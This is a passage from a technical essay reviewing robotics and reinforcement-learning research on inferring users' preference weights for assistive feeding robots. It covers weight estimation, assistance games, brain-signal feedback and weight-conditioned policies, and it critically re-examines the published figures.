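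The robot with estimated weights scored higher than the robot with the true reward, which is odd because knowing the true weights can't be a disadvantage in itself. The robot with estimated weights must have had some other advantage, or better luck in training. Qin and colleagues credit its explicit model of the user's behaviour, which is plausible, since the robot with the true reward had no movement predictor. They didn't test a robot with both the predictor and the true weights, which would have shown how much the user loses when the robot has to estimate the weights.

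### Most of the gain comes from predicting movement

With the predictor alone, the user's reward was 118.2, and adding the weight estimator raised it to 118.7. The predictor therefore accounts for 9.1 of the 9.6 points gained over plain PPO, even though it uses no information about preferences.

*Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* provides independent support for predicting what people will do. It reports that assistive robots benefit from learning directly from the history of interaction, and that training them to predict human actions also lets them keep adjusting to a new partner. A robot that can predict where a user's mouth will be in half a second will spill less and press less, whatever the user prefers.

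The weight estimator changed the robot's behaviour. It lowered the spill penalty from 2.90 to 0.65, the penalty for force away from the mouth from 0.69 to 0.47, and the high-force penalty from 4.64 to 0.32. Together, these penalties fell by 6.8 points. But the user's reward, which is the task reward minus the weighted penalties, rose by only 0.4 points.

The most likely explanation is that the robot gave up task reward to avoid faults. In the tables that cover a single simulated user, every spill penalty is a multiple of 0.5, as 20 attempts and a weight of 10 per spill would produce, so the published penalties seem to include the weights already. If so, the robot with both modules lost about 6 points of task reward and avoided nearly 7 points of penalties, which is close to an even trade by the users' true weights. A carer might still prefer this robot, because the person being fed may not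 mind a less direct path if the spoon presses on their lip less often.

The high-force figures come with a further problem. Plain PPO has a high-force penalty of 4.645 in one table and 18.581 in another, although every other figure for it is the same in both. The second number is four times the first, so one is probably the average over the four users and the other is their sum. It's unclear which of the two the figure of 4.642 for the predictor alone is, and this affects which module deserves the credit:

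| If 4.642 is | Plain PPO | Predictor alone | Both modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| An average | 4.65 | 4.64 | 0.32 |
| A sum over four users | 4.65 | 1.16 | 0.32 |

The weight estimator reduced high force in both cases. In the first, it accounted for the whole reduction, and the predictor had no effect. In the second, each module removed about three-quarters of the high force that remained. The figure for both modules together, 0.319, is the same in the two tables, so it is presumably an average in each.

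The test of blending is also hard to interpret. On one version of the feeding task, the user's reward was 103.7 without blending, 111.0 with γ at 0.1, 108.1 at 0.3 and 113.7 at 0.5. All three blended versions beat the unblended one, which is some evidence that keeping old estimates helps. But the reward doesn't rise steadily with γ, and the spill penalty was 2.5 without blending, then 6.5, 2.0 and 0.5 as γ increased. If the penalty is 10 points per spilled piece of food and there were 20 attempts, those figures correspond to 5, 13, 4 and 1 pieces. Differences that small could easily be chance. The results for other tasks and robots match the 0.3 version, so Qin and colleagues at least didn't report them with the best-scoring setting.

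### The user's wishes or the robot's clumsiness?

Qin and colleagues never compare the estimated weights with the true ones, though they could easily have done so because they chose the true weights themselves. Their evidence that the estimator works is that the penalties fell. But any positive weights on spills and force would teach a robot to spill less and press less. They didn't test a robot that used the simulator's default weights for every user, which might have done equally well. They also didn't test a robot that received the estimate for the wrong user, which would have been an even better check.

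The estimates are also open to doubt. Palan and colleagues' rule makes sense for a demonstration because the person is steering. If they spill six pieces of food when they could have avoided it, they probably don't mind spills much. A robot that can't yet hold a spoon level also spills six pieces, but its spills aren't evidence of how much the person being fed minds them.

Suppose the robot considers two possible users, one with weights (0.99, 0.11) for spills and force, and one with (0.11, 0.99). It gives each a probability of 50 per cent and sets the consistency b to 1. On its first attempt, it spills six pieces and applies one unit of excess force.

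| Candidate | Weighted penalties | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Spill-averse | 0.99 × 6 + 0.11 × 1 = 6.05 | 1% |
| Force-averse | 0.11 × 6 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.65 | 99% |

After one clumsy attempt, the robot is almost certain that the user doesn't mind spills, even though the user might have sat still while hating every one. If the robot then trained on this estimate, it would focus on reducing force and keep spilling, and its later attempts would seem to confirm the mistake.

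Qin and colleagues partly address this. The gate keeps the estimate out of the reward until the robot is fairly competent, and the blending quickly reduces the influence of the worst early attempts. They also argue that the estimates become more certain because the policy becomes more consistent during training. However, a robot can behave consistently and still be persistently wrong about its user. Once the estimate is part of the reward, the robot reduces whichever fault has the most weight, so the total for that fault falls and the rule increases its weight further.

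The task reward could push the estimate in the same direction for every user. The robot is rewarded for getting food into the mouth, so it learns to spill less even if nobody minds spills. As spills become rarer, the rule raises the probability that the user minds them. This is usually correct for the simulated users, because three of the four have weight vectors that are within three degrees of one another and point almost entirely toward spills. The fourth user minds force most, and the feeding averages don't show how well the robot served that user.

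The program may not have used Palan and colleagues' rule exactly. Unlike the original rule, the formula Qin and colleagues print for their sampler puts the penalty totals inside a logarithm, and they don't explain the difference. The objection applies either way, because any rule based only on penalty totals mixes the user's wishes with the robot's skill.

To separate them, the robot would have to consider what the user did in the situation the robot had created. If a spoon comes in fast and the user draws back, the robot would compare how likely a force-averse user and a spill-averse user would each be to draw back from that spoon. The robot's clumsiness then affects both candidates equally and cancels out. This comparison requires a model of how each kind of user behaves. Qin and colleagues' first module predicts the user's movements, but without considering the weights, and the second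 module doesn't use its predictions.

The estimated weights are also too small for three of the four users. The sampler is limited to vectors with a length of at most 1, while the true vectors have lengths of about 0.1, 5, 10 and 10. Even with perfect proportions, these users' estimated penalties are at most a fifth of their true size. Weights that are too small make a robot accept extra spills for a little more task reward, as they did under Setting 3. This matters less when avoiding a fault barely reduces task reward, which may be why the spill penalty still fell so far.

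Qin and colleagues described their results more cautiously when the study appeared in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* in 2025. In the abstract, they replaced their earlier claim of a significant improvement in "user satisfaction" with a claim of better alignment with human preferences "in simulated environments".

### Planning around the uncertainty

Qin and colleagues' robot samples a set of weights and then trains as if they were correct. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead makes the uncertainty part of the robot's problem. It defines a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is. The robot therefore always tries to maximize reward under the person's true weights, even while it has little idea what they are. This differs from learning someone's reward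 and adopting it as the robot's own. A robot that sees a person reaching for coffee every morning should learn to bring them coffee, not to get coffee for itself.

A game between two players with different information is usually extremely hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem with a single decision-maker, in which the human's reward is the hidden part of the state. They also proved that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's posterior over that reward, so the robot doesn't have to remember everything that has happened.

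If the robot will learn nothing more, its best policy maximizes reward for the posterior's average weights. In the original feeding example, with the spill-averse and force-averse users equally likely, that policy is the middle way, which is worth 40 points to either user. Averaging the weights would serve two users with known preferences poorly, but it is right here because the robot has one user and doesn't know which preferences that user has.

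The best policy changes if the robot can still learn. Suppose it feeds one mouthful the firm way, and the user's reaction reveals which kind of user it is. That mouthful is worth 46 or 14 points, or 30 on average, which is 10 fewer than the middle way. But every later mouthful is then worth 46 instead of 40, so the experiment raises the expected total if at least two more mouthfuls follow. A robot that solves the POMDP takes this into account automatically. Qin and colleagues' robot doesn't, because its reward doesn't depend on what it might learn from an attempt. For a person with a sensitive mouth, it would be better to run the experiment with the light spoon.

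The human in this game also has a reason to act in ways that teach the robot. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a person makes two office items by hand, and then a robot makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. The person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. If only their own two items mattered, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot would then conclude that they much prefer staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If they make one of each instead, their own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot correctly infers that they value both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Most methods for learning from demonstrations rule out this kind of teaching because they assume that the person does the task as well as possible.

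Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the effect on a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen rewards. A program simulated the human, either going straight for the highest reward or taking a path that would show the robot more about the reward. The robot's regret was lower after the instructive paths. Regret was lowest when the robot assumed that the human was fairly consistent but not perfect. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from what it sees, and one that expects perfect behaviour can't distinguish rewards that lead to the same best path.

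Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how much can depend on whether the robot expects to be taught. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks, and two blocks are already stacked. The person wants one of two shapes. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants A and puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes the person is working as if alone calculates that someone who wants A would always do that, and someone who wants B would do it half the time. If it gave A a probability of b beforehand, it now gives it

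$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

With b at 0.2, this is only 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and builds the wrong shape. It would make the same mistake whenever b is below one-third, however careful the person is. Putting a block on top would not help the person either, since only B has one there, so no move gets them what they want.

A robot does better if it treats the move as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted B could have put their block on top, which can only mean B, without losing anything. Since they didn't, they must want A. If the person is perfectly rational, the robot becomes certain after one move, whatever it assumed at first.

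The same limit applies to reading preferences from ordinary behaviour at meals. If spill-averse and force-averse users lean toward the spoon in the same way, the robot can't tell them apart by watching them lean. Treating their movements as deliberate signals could help, but only if users actually send such signals. The robot would also read meaning into a head turned because a door slammed. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that earlier researchers have raised this objection, but reply that such a robot is at least more responsive to what people do, which gives them more control over it. That is a good argument for the block example, the only case in which they have tested the idea so far, but a weaker one for a spoon that might stop or speed up at every twitch.

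### Larger games and real people

Exact planning is possible only in small games. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the first efficient learning methods with guarantees for a repeated version. In each round, the human sees their own current preference and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. Over many rounds, their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share in every such game, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false.

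The 63 per cent is a guarantee for the worst case, and ordinary assistance may well be easier. A bigger obstacle for a feeding robot is that the assistant in this model learns the reward after every round. The robot would have to get the reward from the user after every mouthful, which amounts to asking.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tried a much larger game in practice. Their assistant helps a person build a house in Minecraft without knowing which of more than $10^{400}$ possible houses the person wants. Trained with plain PPO, the first version of the assistant built none of the house, and the best of several improved versions built 7 per cent. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to do almost nothing. Qin and colleagues use their gate to protect a feeding robot against the same outcome.

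Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO failed because it had to learn both what the person wants and what to do about it at once, from a very noisy reward. They separated these two tasks. One part of their neural network predicts the goal from everything that has happened so far, and another predicts the person's next action. A search program then uses both predictions to try out sequences of moves before the assistant acts. This assistant built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the simulated person's actions from 200 to 158.

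Real people then built houses with the assistant. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. The assistant learned from corrections without any rule for doing so. When a person broke one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

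This is the best evidence so far that a machine can work out what real people want from what they do, while helping them. But building a house is still quite different from feeding someone with a spoon. A house is a list of blocks, whereas a preference weight describes how much of one fault a user would accept to avoid another, and a wrong block is easier to undo than a jab to the lip. The network also learned to predict goals by training on thousands of houses for which the right answer was known. Qin and colleagues knew the right answers too, but didn't use them because they wanted a method that would work for a user whose weights nobody knows.

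A side experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues casts doubt on simulated users like theirs. They compared several programs that imitate human builders with recordings of five real people. The program trained with PPO to maximize reward was the worst at predicting what people did next, with an average prediction error (cross-entropy) of 12.2, compared with 1.9 for the best program trained to copy the recordings. It also built much faster than people, finishing 79 per cent of a house in three minutes, compared with 25 per cent for real people.

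Qin and colleagues also trained their simulated user with PPO, for as long as they trained the robot, so it moves its head in whatever way earns the most reward. A real user has no such training and may have little control over their head. The movement predictor, which brought most of the gain, learned from the unusually skilful simulated user.

### Feedback from brain signals

Some users can hardly move at all, so their behaviour tells the robot very little. When people see a machine make a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response within moments, whether or not they do anything about it. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, uses these *error-related potentials* as a reward. Electrodes on the scalp record the signal, and a small neural network estimates the probability p that the person has just noticed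 an error. The robot then receives

$$r = 1 - p$$

in addition to its ordinary reward for finishing the task and avoiding collisions.

Kim tested this with a simulated arm that had to pick up a can and carry it past four obstacles. The table gives the arm's success rate and how directly it moved, both measured late in training.

| Reward | Success | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Success and collisions only | 0.00 | 0.60 |
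| With brain signals | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| With detailed hand-written guidance | 0.54 | 0.74 |

The robot succeeded in two attempts out of five with the brain signals and never without them. The network that read the signals was right about 70 to 90 per cent of the time for most people, which was evidently accurate enough to help. In a further test, the robot learned best when the brain signals had the largest of three weights in its reward. Kim calls the results comparable to those with hand-written guidance. The averages don't quite support this, but success rates varied so much that the gap may not mean much.

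While training the simulated arm, the program replayed brain signals from an existing set of recordings of 12 people who had watched a different robot make mistakes. Because none of them had watched the arm, something other than their reactions had to determine when to replay a recording of an error. The experiment shows that a robot can learn from a signal this noisy, but not that people's brains would produce error signals in response to the movements they dislike.

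Even a perfect reading would give the robot only the probability that something was wrong, without distinguishing a spill from a spoon pressing too hard. But the robot measures spills and forces itself, so over a few meals it could estimate the weights from how strongly the error signal tends to follow each one. Kim's recordings can't test this idea, because the people in them were watching a robot make mistakes that didn't involve food or force on their own bodies.

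## How can one trained policy serve users with different weights?

Suppose the robot has learned that a new user minds a spill nine times as much as a unit of force. It still needs a policy for feeding someone with those preferences. Erickson and colleagues found that training one takes hours, and the robot would have to start again whenever its estimate changed.

A designer could train policies for many weight vectors in advance and give each user the closest one, but the number of policies grows very quickly with the number of penalties. If the weights are shares that add up to 1, in steps of 0.1, there are 11 combinations for two penalties, 66 for three, 1,001 for five, and 8,008 for the seven in Erickson and colleagues' simulator. Training 8,008 policies one after another, at 10 hours each, would take about nine years.

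Most of that work would be wasted, because many weight vectors have the same best policy. In the original feeding example, the firm way is best for anyone who minds a spill more than three times as much as a unit of force, whether the ratio is 4 or 400. In *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018) mapped the best policies for a simulated mining cart that collects two ores and burns fuel. They found that the whole space of weights had only seven regions, each with its own best policy. A designer can't map these regions for a feeding robot without first finding the policies.

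### One network, many imaginary users

A *weight-conditioned policy* is a single network that takes the weight vector as an extra input. Training it adds little to the usual loop:

1. At the start of each attempt, the program draws a random weight vector.
2. At every time step, the network receives those weights along with the robot's sensor readings.
3. The program scores the attempt with the same weights.
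4. The learning algorithm makes actions that scored well more likely when the network receives similar weights.

The network therefore trains on the weights of thousands of imaginary users. For a real user, the robot feeds its estimate of their weights into the network, which changes the robot's behaviour without further training. The 2026 navigation robot that turned spoken remarks into four weights depends on this kind of policy.

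In the notation for feeding, training maximizes

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{w}\,\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{task}} - w\cdot\Phi\big]$$

where the outer average runs over the weights that the program draws. A policy can score well on this average while serving a few users badly, provided their weights rarely come up.

A weight-conditioned network that trains for a long time on one set of weights may also overfit to them and forget what it learned for others. Abels and colleagues studied this problem for robots whose weights change during use, for instance because fuel gets more expensive. A feeding robot that kept learning in one person's home for a month could have the same problem when it moved to the next person.

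To fix this, they use every stored step twice, once with the current weights and once with weights picked at random from those the robot has encountered before. They also keep a reserve of old trajectories, chosen for their varied results, so that a month of gentle feeding doesn't erase all the examples of clean feeding.

### Borrowing from other users

Yang and colleagues' *envelope Q-learning* goes further by letting the network use a solution it found for one user to help another. *Q-learning* trains a network to predict how much reward will follow from each available action, and the robot then takes the action with the highest prediction. The prediction is normally a single number, but envelope Q-learning predicts a vector with one entry for each objective. The robot can multiply a prediction of "4 spills and no force" by any user's weights, whereas a prediction of "36 points lost" is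 useful only for the weights used to calculate it.

The network learns by comparing its prediction with a target: the results of the current step plus its own prediction for the next state, s′. Abels and colleagues choose the next action a using only predictions made for the current user's weights w:

$$y = r + \gamma\,Q(s', a^*, w), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a}\; w\cdot Q(s',a,w)$$

Here r is the vector of results from the current step, and γ is a discount that makes later results count slightly less. Envelope Q-learning also searches through predictions made for other weights, w′:

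$$y = r + \gamma\,Q(s', a^*, w^*), \qquad (a^*, w^*) = \arg\max_{a,\,w'}\; w\cdot Q(s',a,w')$$

The current user's weights still decide which prediction is best, but the prediction itself may come from practice for somebody else.

Suppose the network has learned the firm and light ways of feeding but has matched them to the wrong users. For the spill-averse weights (9, 1), it predicts the light way, with 4 spills and no force, which gives that user a penalty of 36 points. For the force-averse weights (1, 9), it predicts the firm way, with no spills and 4 units of force. Under the first rule, the robot has to find the firm way again while practising for the spill-averse user. Under the second, it checks the prediction for the force-averse user, calculates that the firm way would give the spill-averse user a penalty of only 4 points, and uses that as the target.

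The robot can also reuse its experience. Whether food lands on the user's shirt doesn't depend on how much the user minds, so the program can rescore each stored step with many different weights.

Yang and colleagues proved that repeating the exact update leads to predictions that are optimal for every weight vector. But the program searches only a small sample of weights at each update, so the evidence that it works comes from experiments. The table compares this method with Abels and colleagues' method.

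| Task | Measure | Abels and colleagues | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among 64 fruits | Coverage of the best solutions (1 is perfect) | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Choosing among 64 fruits | Average loss compared with the best choice | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Restaurant booking by dialogue | Average score by users' weights | 2.38 | 2.65 |
| Super Mario | Average score by users' weights | 163 | 321 |

In the fruit task, the program moves down a branching tree to one of 64 fruits, which contain different amounts of six nutrients. Each fruit is the best choice for some weights. On an easier treasure-hunting task, the two methods performed almost equally well. The Super Mario scores varied a lot between runs, but the difference between the methods was statistically significant.

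All four tasks have a short list of actions, whereas a feeding arm can change its seven joint angles by any small amount. The update would need adapting for an arm because the program couldn't check every action.

### Searching for weights with the policy frozen

A trained weight-conditioned policy can also be used to find weights. Yang and colleagues gave their program a new task in which it received only a total score after each attempt, without the breakdown or the weights. The program kept the network fixed and searched for the input weights that earned the highest score. It started with a bell curve over possible weight vectors, drew one, made an attempt with it and moved the centre of the curve towards weights that scored well.

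In the fruit task, all the hidden weight was on one nutrient. After 15 attempts, the program had given the right nutrient at least 75 per cent of the weight in all six tests. Super Mario was harder. After 100 attempts, the right objective had the largest weight in three of five tests. In one of the other two, the program gave the right objective 23 per cent of the weight and a wrong one 39 per cent.

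Real users rarely care about only one thing, so their weights would probably be harder to find. The user would also have to score 15 or more mouthfuls, including some that the robot delivered with badly wrong weights. But unlike asking about weights directly, the search looks for the input that produces the behaviour the user scores highest, so it might find something useful even for a person whose preferences don't fit a weighted sum.

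### Five priorities for a robot in a house

*Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) combined a weight-conditioned policy with three ways of estimating a user's weights. A simulated robot uses a camera to search a house for an object. It has up to 500 steps, and it succeeds if it is within a metre of the object and has it in view when it declares that it has finished.

The robot has five objectives: finishing quickly, taking a short path, exploring the house, looking at many objects, and safety, which means avoiding obstacles and places where it could get stuck. At the start of each attempt, the program draws five weights that add up to 1, with every combination equally likely. The robot trained for 130 million steps in 10,000 simulated houses, and the researchers tested it in 67 new ones.

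The table shows the results of giving one objective four times the weight of each of the others. Higher exploration and safety scores are better.

| Objective with extra weight | Found the object | Average steps | Exploration | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 86 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Finishing quickly | 56% | 52 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| Exploring the house | 68% | 159 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Safety | 50% | 52 | 0.08 | 0.83 |

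The weights clearly changed the robot's behaviour, and each objective in the table did best when it had the extra weight. But extra weight on safety also made the robot worse at its task, which it failed half the time. It took only 52 steps on average, so in most failures it can't have run out of time and must have declared success too early. A feeding robot with a similar reward might become gentler partly by abandoning some attempts to deliver food.

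Hwang and colleagues also trained five separate policies, each with extra weight on one objective. The separate safety policy performed almost the same as the shared one, with a safety score of 0.83 and a success rate of 48 per cent. The separate exploration policy explored nearly three times as much as the shared policy but found the object in only 20 per cent of attempts. The separate policy for short paths scored worse on that objective than the shared policy. Sharing a network therefore did little harm here, and practising with many weights may have helped the robot avoid extremes.

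### Three ways to choose the input

To personalize the robot, Hwang and colleagues kept the network fixed and estimated only the five weights.

**A demonstration.** A person steers the robot through one search. The program then looks for weights under which the policy would have been most likely to take the same actions, by minimizing

$$L(w) = -\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t;\, w)$$

where π is the probability that the policy takes the person's action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. Older methods often have to train a new policy for each candidate set of weights, but here the program adjusts five numbers. It repeats the search from several starting points and averages the results.

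In an ordinary comparison, the user picks the better of two trajectories, and the program finds the weights that make the user's answers most likely under the noisy-choice model. Hwang and colleagues also invented a group version, in which the user picks the better of two groups of trajectories. One group might come from a robot that stresses safety and the other from a robot that stresses short paths. The program then eliminates the region of weights that produced the losing group. Groups help because a single trajectory may look careless or slow by chance.

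**Language.** The user describes the situation, and ChatGPT turns the description into five weights. The best version asked it to reason step by step.

The researchers tested all three on scenarios such as finding something at midnight without waking a child. They measured how similar the estimated weights were to weights chosen by experts, where 1 means identical proportions. They also showed people a scenario with two trajectories, one made for that scenario and one for another, and asked which fitted better. Guessing would give a win rate of 0.50.

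| Evidence from the user | Similarity to experts' weights | Win rate with people |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 50 comparisons of two trajectories | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| 25 comparisons of groups of two | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| 10 comparisons of groups of five | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| One description in words | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Comparing groups of two was best on both measures. It requires fewer answers, but the user still sees 100 trajectories, as in the other two comparison methods. Giving fewer answers could still save real effort for someone who spells them out letter by letter with their eyes, but it may not for someone who gets tired from concentrating.

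The similarity scores make the estimates look more accurate than they are. In half of the example answers that experts wrote for ChatGPT, one objective gets a weight of 0.6 and the other four get 0.1 each. A robot that ignored the user and weighted all five objectives equally would score 0.71 against such an answer. If the experts chose weights like these for the test scenarios, one demonstration did no better than equal weights, and the description and the 50 paired comparisons did worse.

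The paired comparisons probably failed because the program put all the weight on one objective. Hwang and colleagues used a version of the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality, to measure how concentrated the estimates were. The paired method scored 0.80 with any number of answers, and an ordinary Gini index reaches 0.80 when one of five objectives has all the weight. With 50 answers, the program seems to have usually picked the wrong objective. With 500, its similarity rose to 0.90.

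### Why did words beat a demonstration?

The description had a lower similarity than the demonstration but a higher win rate, which is possible because the two scores measure different things. Suppose the correct weights in each of five scenarios are 0.6 for one objective and 0.1 for each of the others. A method that always gives equal weights would have an average similarity of 0.71, but the robot would behave the same way in every scenario, so people could only guess which trajectory belongs to which scenario.

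A second method gets two scenarios exactly right but emphasizes the wrong objective in the other three, and its average similarity is only 0.63. It should still win more often than chance, because people can see that the robot is doing what the situation requires in the two scenarios it gets right.

Something like this may have happened in the study. Hwang and colleagues told ChatGPT to make the weights "spiked", with the most important one far above the least important. A demonstration tends to give flatter estimates, because many weight vectors can lead to the same path through a house. But the measured concentration was only slightly higher for the description (0.39) than for the demonstration (0.35), so this can't be the whole explanation. ChatGPT and the human judges both worked from written scenarios, which may also have led them to similar interpretations.

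The difference between the win rates, 0.60 against 0.56, is also small: less than one extra win in the 20 pairings that five scenarios give. The result is weak evidence that a sentence is better than a demonstration, but reasonable evidence that it can be about as useful, which matters for people who can't steer a robot.

### Learning to recognize weights from behaviour

A weight-conditioned policy can also generate training data for estimating weights. The researcher runs it with thousands of known weight vectors, records what it does, and trains a second network to predict the weights from the behaviour. *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Mannion and Mason, 2024) describes a method based on this idea, called dynamic weight-based preference inference (DWPI). Once trained, the second network can estimate a person's weights in one pass,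 without asking them questions or running a search.

On three small simulated tasks, DWPI was faster and more accurate than two earlier methods. It also stayed accurate when the demonstrations were not optimal, which is encouraging because few people steer a robot arm well. But those demonstrations came from a program with noise added to its behaviour, and that noise may not resemble the mistakes a person makes.

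The second network can't distinguish between users for whom the policy behaves identically. In the original feeding example, the firm way is best for every user whose spill weight is between 75 and 100 per cent of the total. Given the firm way as input, a network trained to minimize its average squared error would output the average of those users' spill weights, perhaps 87.5 per cent. That estimate still leads to the right behaviour, because a way of feeding that is best for two users is also best for anyone whose weights lie between theirs. The error could matter later, when a new food offers different trade-offs between spills and force.

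### A humanoid with a dial

Most of these methods were developed in games and small simulations. In *PCHC*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) put a weight-conditioned policy on a real two-legged robot, the Unitree G1 humanoid. They trained it to walk and to get up after a fall. When getting up, the robot has to trade energy use against resistance to being pushed over.

Their reward keeps the task separate from the preferences. After each action, separate networks estimate how much better than expected it was for the task and for each objective, and the program combines the estimates:

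$$\hat A = \hat A_{\text{task}} + \sum_i w_i\,\hat A_i$$

The preference weights don't apply to the task term, so the reward for standing up is the same for every user. This suits feeding well, since its task reward is also the same for every user. Leaving the task term unweighted also reduces the robot's incentive to neglect the task when one preference has a high weight.

The policy contains five smaller networks that cover different mixtures of the two objectives, and the user's weights determine how much each network contributes. The table shows simulated results for getting up, with 1,000 robots per setting.

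| Weight on saving energy | Weight on resisting pushes | Average energy (joules) | Still standing after strong pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 463 | 62% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 481 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 518 | 76% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 583 | 92% |
| 0 | 1 | 666 | 97% |

The middle setting used less energy and stayed up more of the time than a comparison policy with fixed weights, which used 550 joules and stayed up 69 per cent of the time. The shared policy also did about as well as separate policies trained for individual settings. In simulation, Li and colleagues could switch abruptly from one extreme setting to the other during the task without making the robot fall.

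Equal changes in a weight don't produce equal changes in behaviour. Increasing the weight on resisting pushes from 0.5 to 0.75 raised the success rate by 16 points, while the next step raised it by only 5. A carer who adjusted a weight like this during a meal might notice nothing at first and then a sudden change.

On the real robot, the two extreme settings behaved as intended. With all the weight on saving energy, the robot got up gently but lost its balance when pushed, and with all the weight on resisting pushes, it stayed up. Li and colleagues don't give success rates for these runs. They say their design mainly suits tasks with two objectives, and a feeding robot has more than two.

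### Learning the objectives as well

All these robots need somebody to define the objectives first. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, remove this requirement with a method called Pb-MORL. A teacher sees two short pieces of behaviour together with a weight vector, and says which piece is better for someone with those weights. A network learns a reward vector $\hat r$ that explains the answers:

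$$P(A \text{ over } B \mid w) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-w\cdot(\hat R_A-\hat R_B)\big)}$$

where $\hat R$ is the learned reward added up over a piece of behaviour. Envelope Q-learning then trains a weight-conditioned policy on the learned rewards, while the teacher keeps answering new questions.

On two of three benchmark tasks, Pb-MORL's average score across users was about as high as with the true rewards. On a simulated energy system and a highway, it did better. Better information about the users can't explain this, since the teacher was a program that computed its answers from the true rewards. Mu and colleagues suggest that the learned reward made training more stable on the highway. This is plausible, because the robot trained with the true rewards got much worse partway through.

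The main obstacle is the number and difficulty of the questions. In each round, the program asked about 300 pairs under 10 weight vectors each, which required 3,000 answers. A person would also struggle to say which mouthful they would prefer if they cared 70 per cent about spills and 30 per cent about force. Someone who could answer that reliably would probably not need a robot to estimate their weights.

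*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead learns a separate reward for each teacher. If our two users were the teachers, the robot would learn one reward from the spill-averse user's answers and another from the force-averse user's. The weights would then set the importance of each person rather than of each fault. LEMUR trains six policies on different mixtures of the teachers' rewards, and each person picks the one they like best. The six share experience during training, but they are separate policies rather than a single policy conditioned on the weights.

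In four simulated tasks with two conflicting teachers, LEMUR came closest to matching a robot trained on the teachers' true rewards. A robot trained on both teachers' answers as if they came from one person made no progress. A care home therefore has good reason to record whose preferences each answer expresses.

The standard experiments used 3,900 answers from each simulated teacher, but 260 were enough to train adequate policies. Two of the researchers then acted as teachers and gave 200 answers each in under half an hour. The resulting robot's movement was a visible compromise between fast and calm. Shankar and colleagues' participants with paralysis would have needed several sessions to give 200 answers.

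Teachers who care about several things may also refuse to choose between two options. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets them answer that the options are incomparable, as someone might if one mouthful is cleaner and the other gentler. The robot can then infer that the options differ on at least two things the person cares about. But Drago and colleagues proved that, with two or more objectives, no model of such answers that meets their basic requirements makes the fitting problem convex, so a learning program can get stuck on a wrong explanation. Their work is theoretical, and no robot has used it yet.

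### Some users get very little practice

The number of weight vectors grows as quickly for a weight-conditioned policy as for separate policies. The network handles this by generalizing between similar weights, which works less well when there are more different behaviours to learn. In Yang and colleagues' fruit task, both methods were close to perfect with 32 fruits. With 128, both covered fewer of the best solutions and served users less well, although envelope Q-learning declined less.

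How the weights enter the network can also matter. When Hwang and colleagues fed in the five weights directly, the robot's success rate had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points across weight settings. Passing the weights through a learned code first reduced this to 2.7 points, with almost the same average success rate.

The random draw itself can leave out the users who matter. Take Qin and colleagues' Setting 4, the simulated user who minds spills most. Spills make up 99 per cent of this user's total weight. If a program draws three weights that add up to 1, with every combination equally likely, the chance that spills get at least 98 per cent is

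$$(1-0.98)^{2} = 0.0004$$

or one attempt in 2,500. In a training run of 50,000 attempts, the robot would practise for someone like this about 20 times. With seven penalties, the exponent becomes 6 and the chance falls to about one in 16 billion.

Much of this problem comes from the units. Suppose the designer chooses units so that, under the default weights, one unit of any fault carries the same penalty as one spill. High force is then measured in units of 20 and force away from the mouth in units of 100. The default user has equal weights and is in the middle of the range. Setting 4 has about half its weight on spills and half on force away from the mouth. Setting 2, which penalises force most, has 90 per cent of its weight on high force, and the robot would practise for users at least that extreme in about 500 of 50,000 attempts.

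Making the weights add up to 1 also removes their overall size, so Settings 0 and 3 give the network the same input. A designer can avoid this by drawing the overall size at random as well, but the network then has one more thing to learn.

Training a care robot would require both the robot's policy and the simulated user's behaviour to depend on the preference weights. If every simulated user moves the same way whatever their weights, the robot learns to change its own behaviour but never encounters the reactions that go with each preference.

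A designer who knew which weights were common could draw those more often during training. This would improve average performance across users, but the robot would practice even less for people with unusual priorities.

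## Can feedback from other users fill the gaps?

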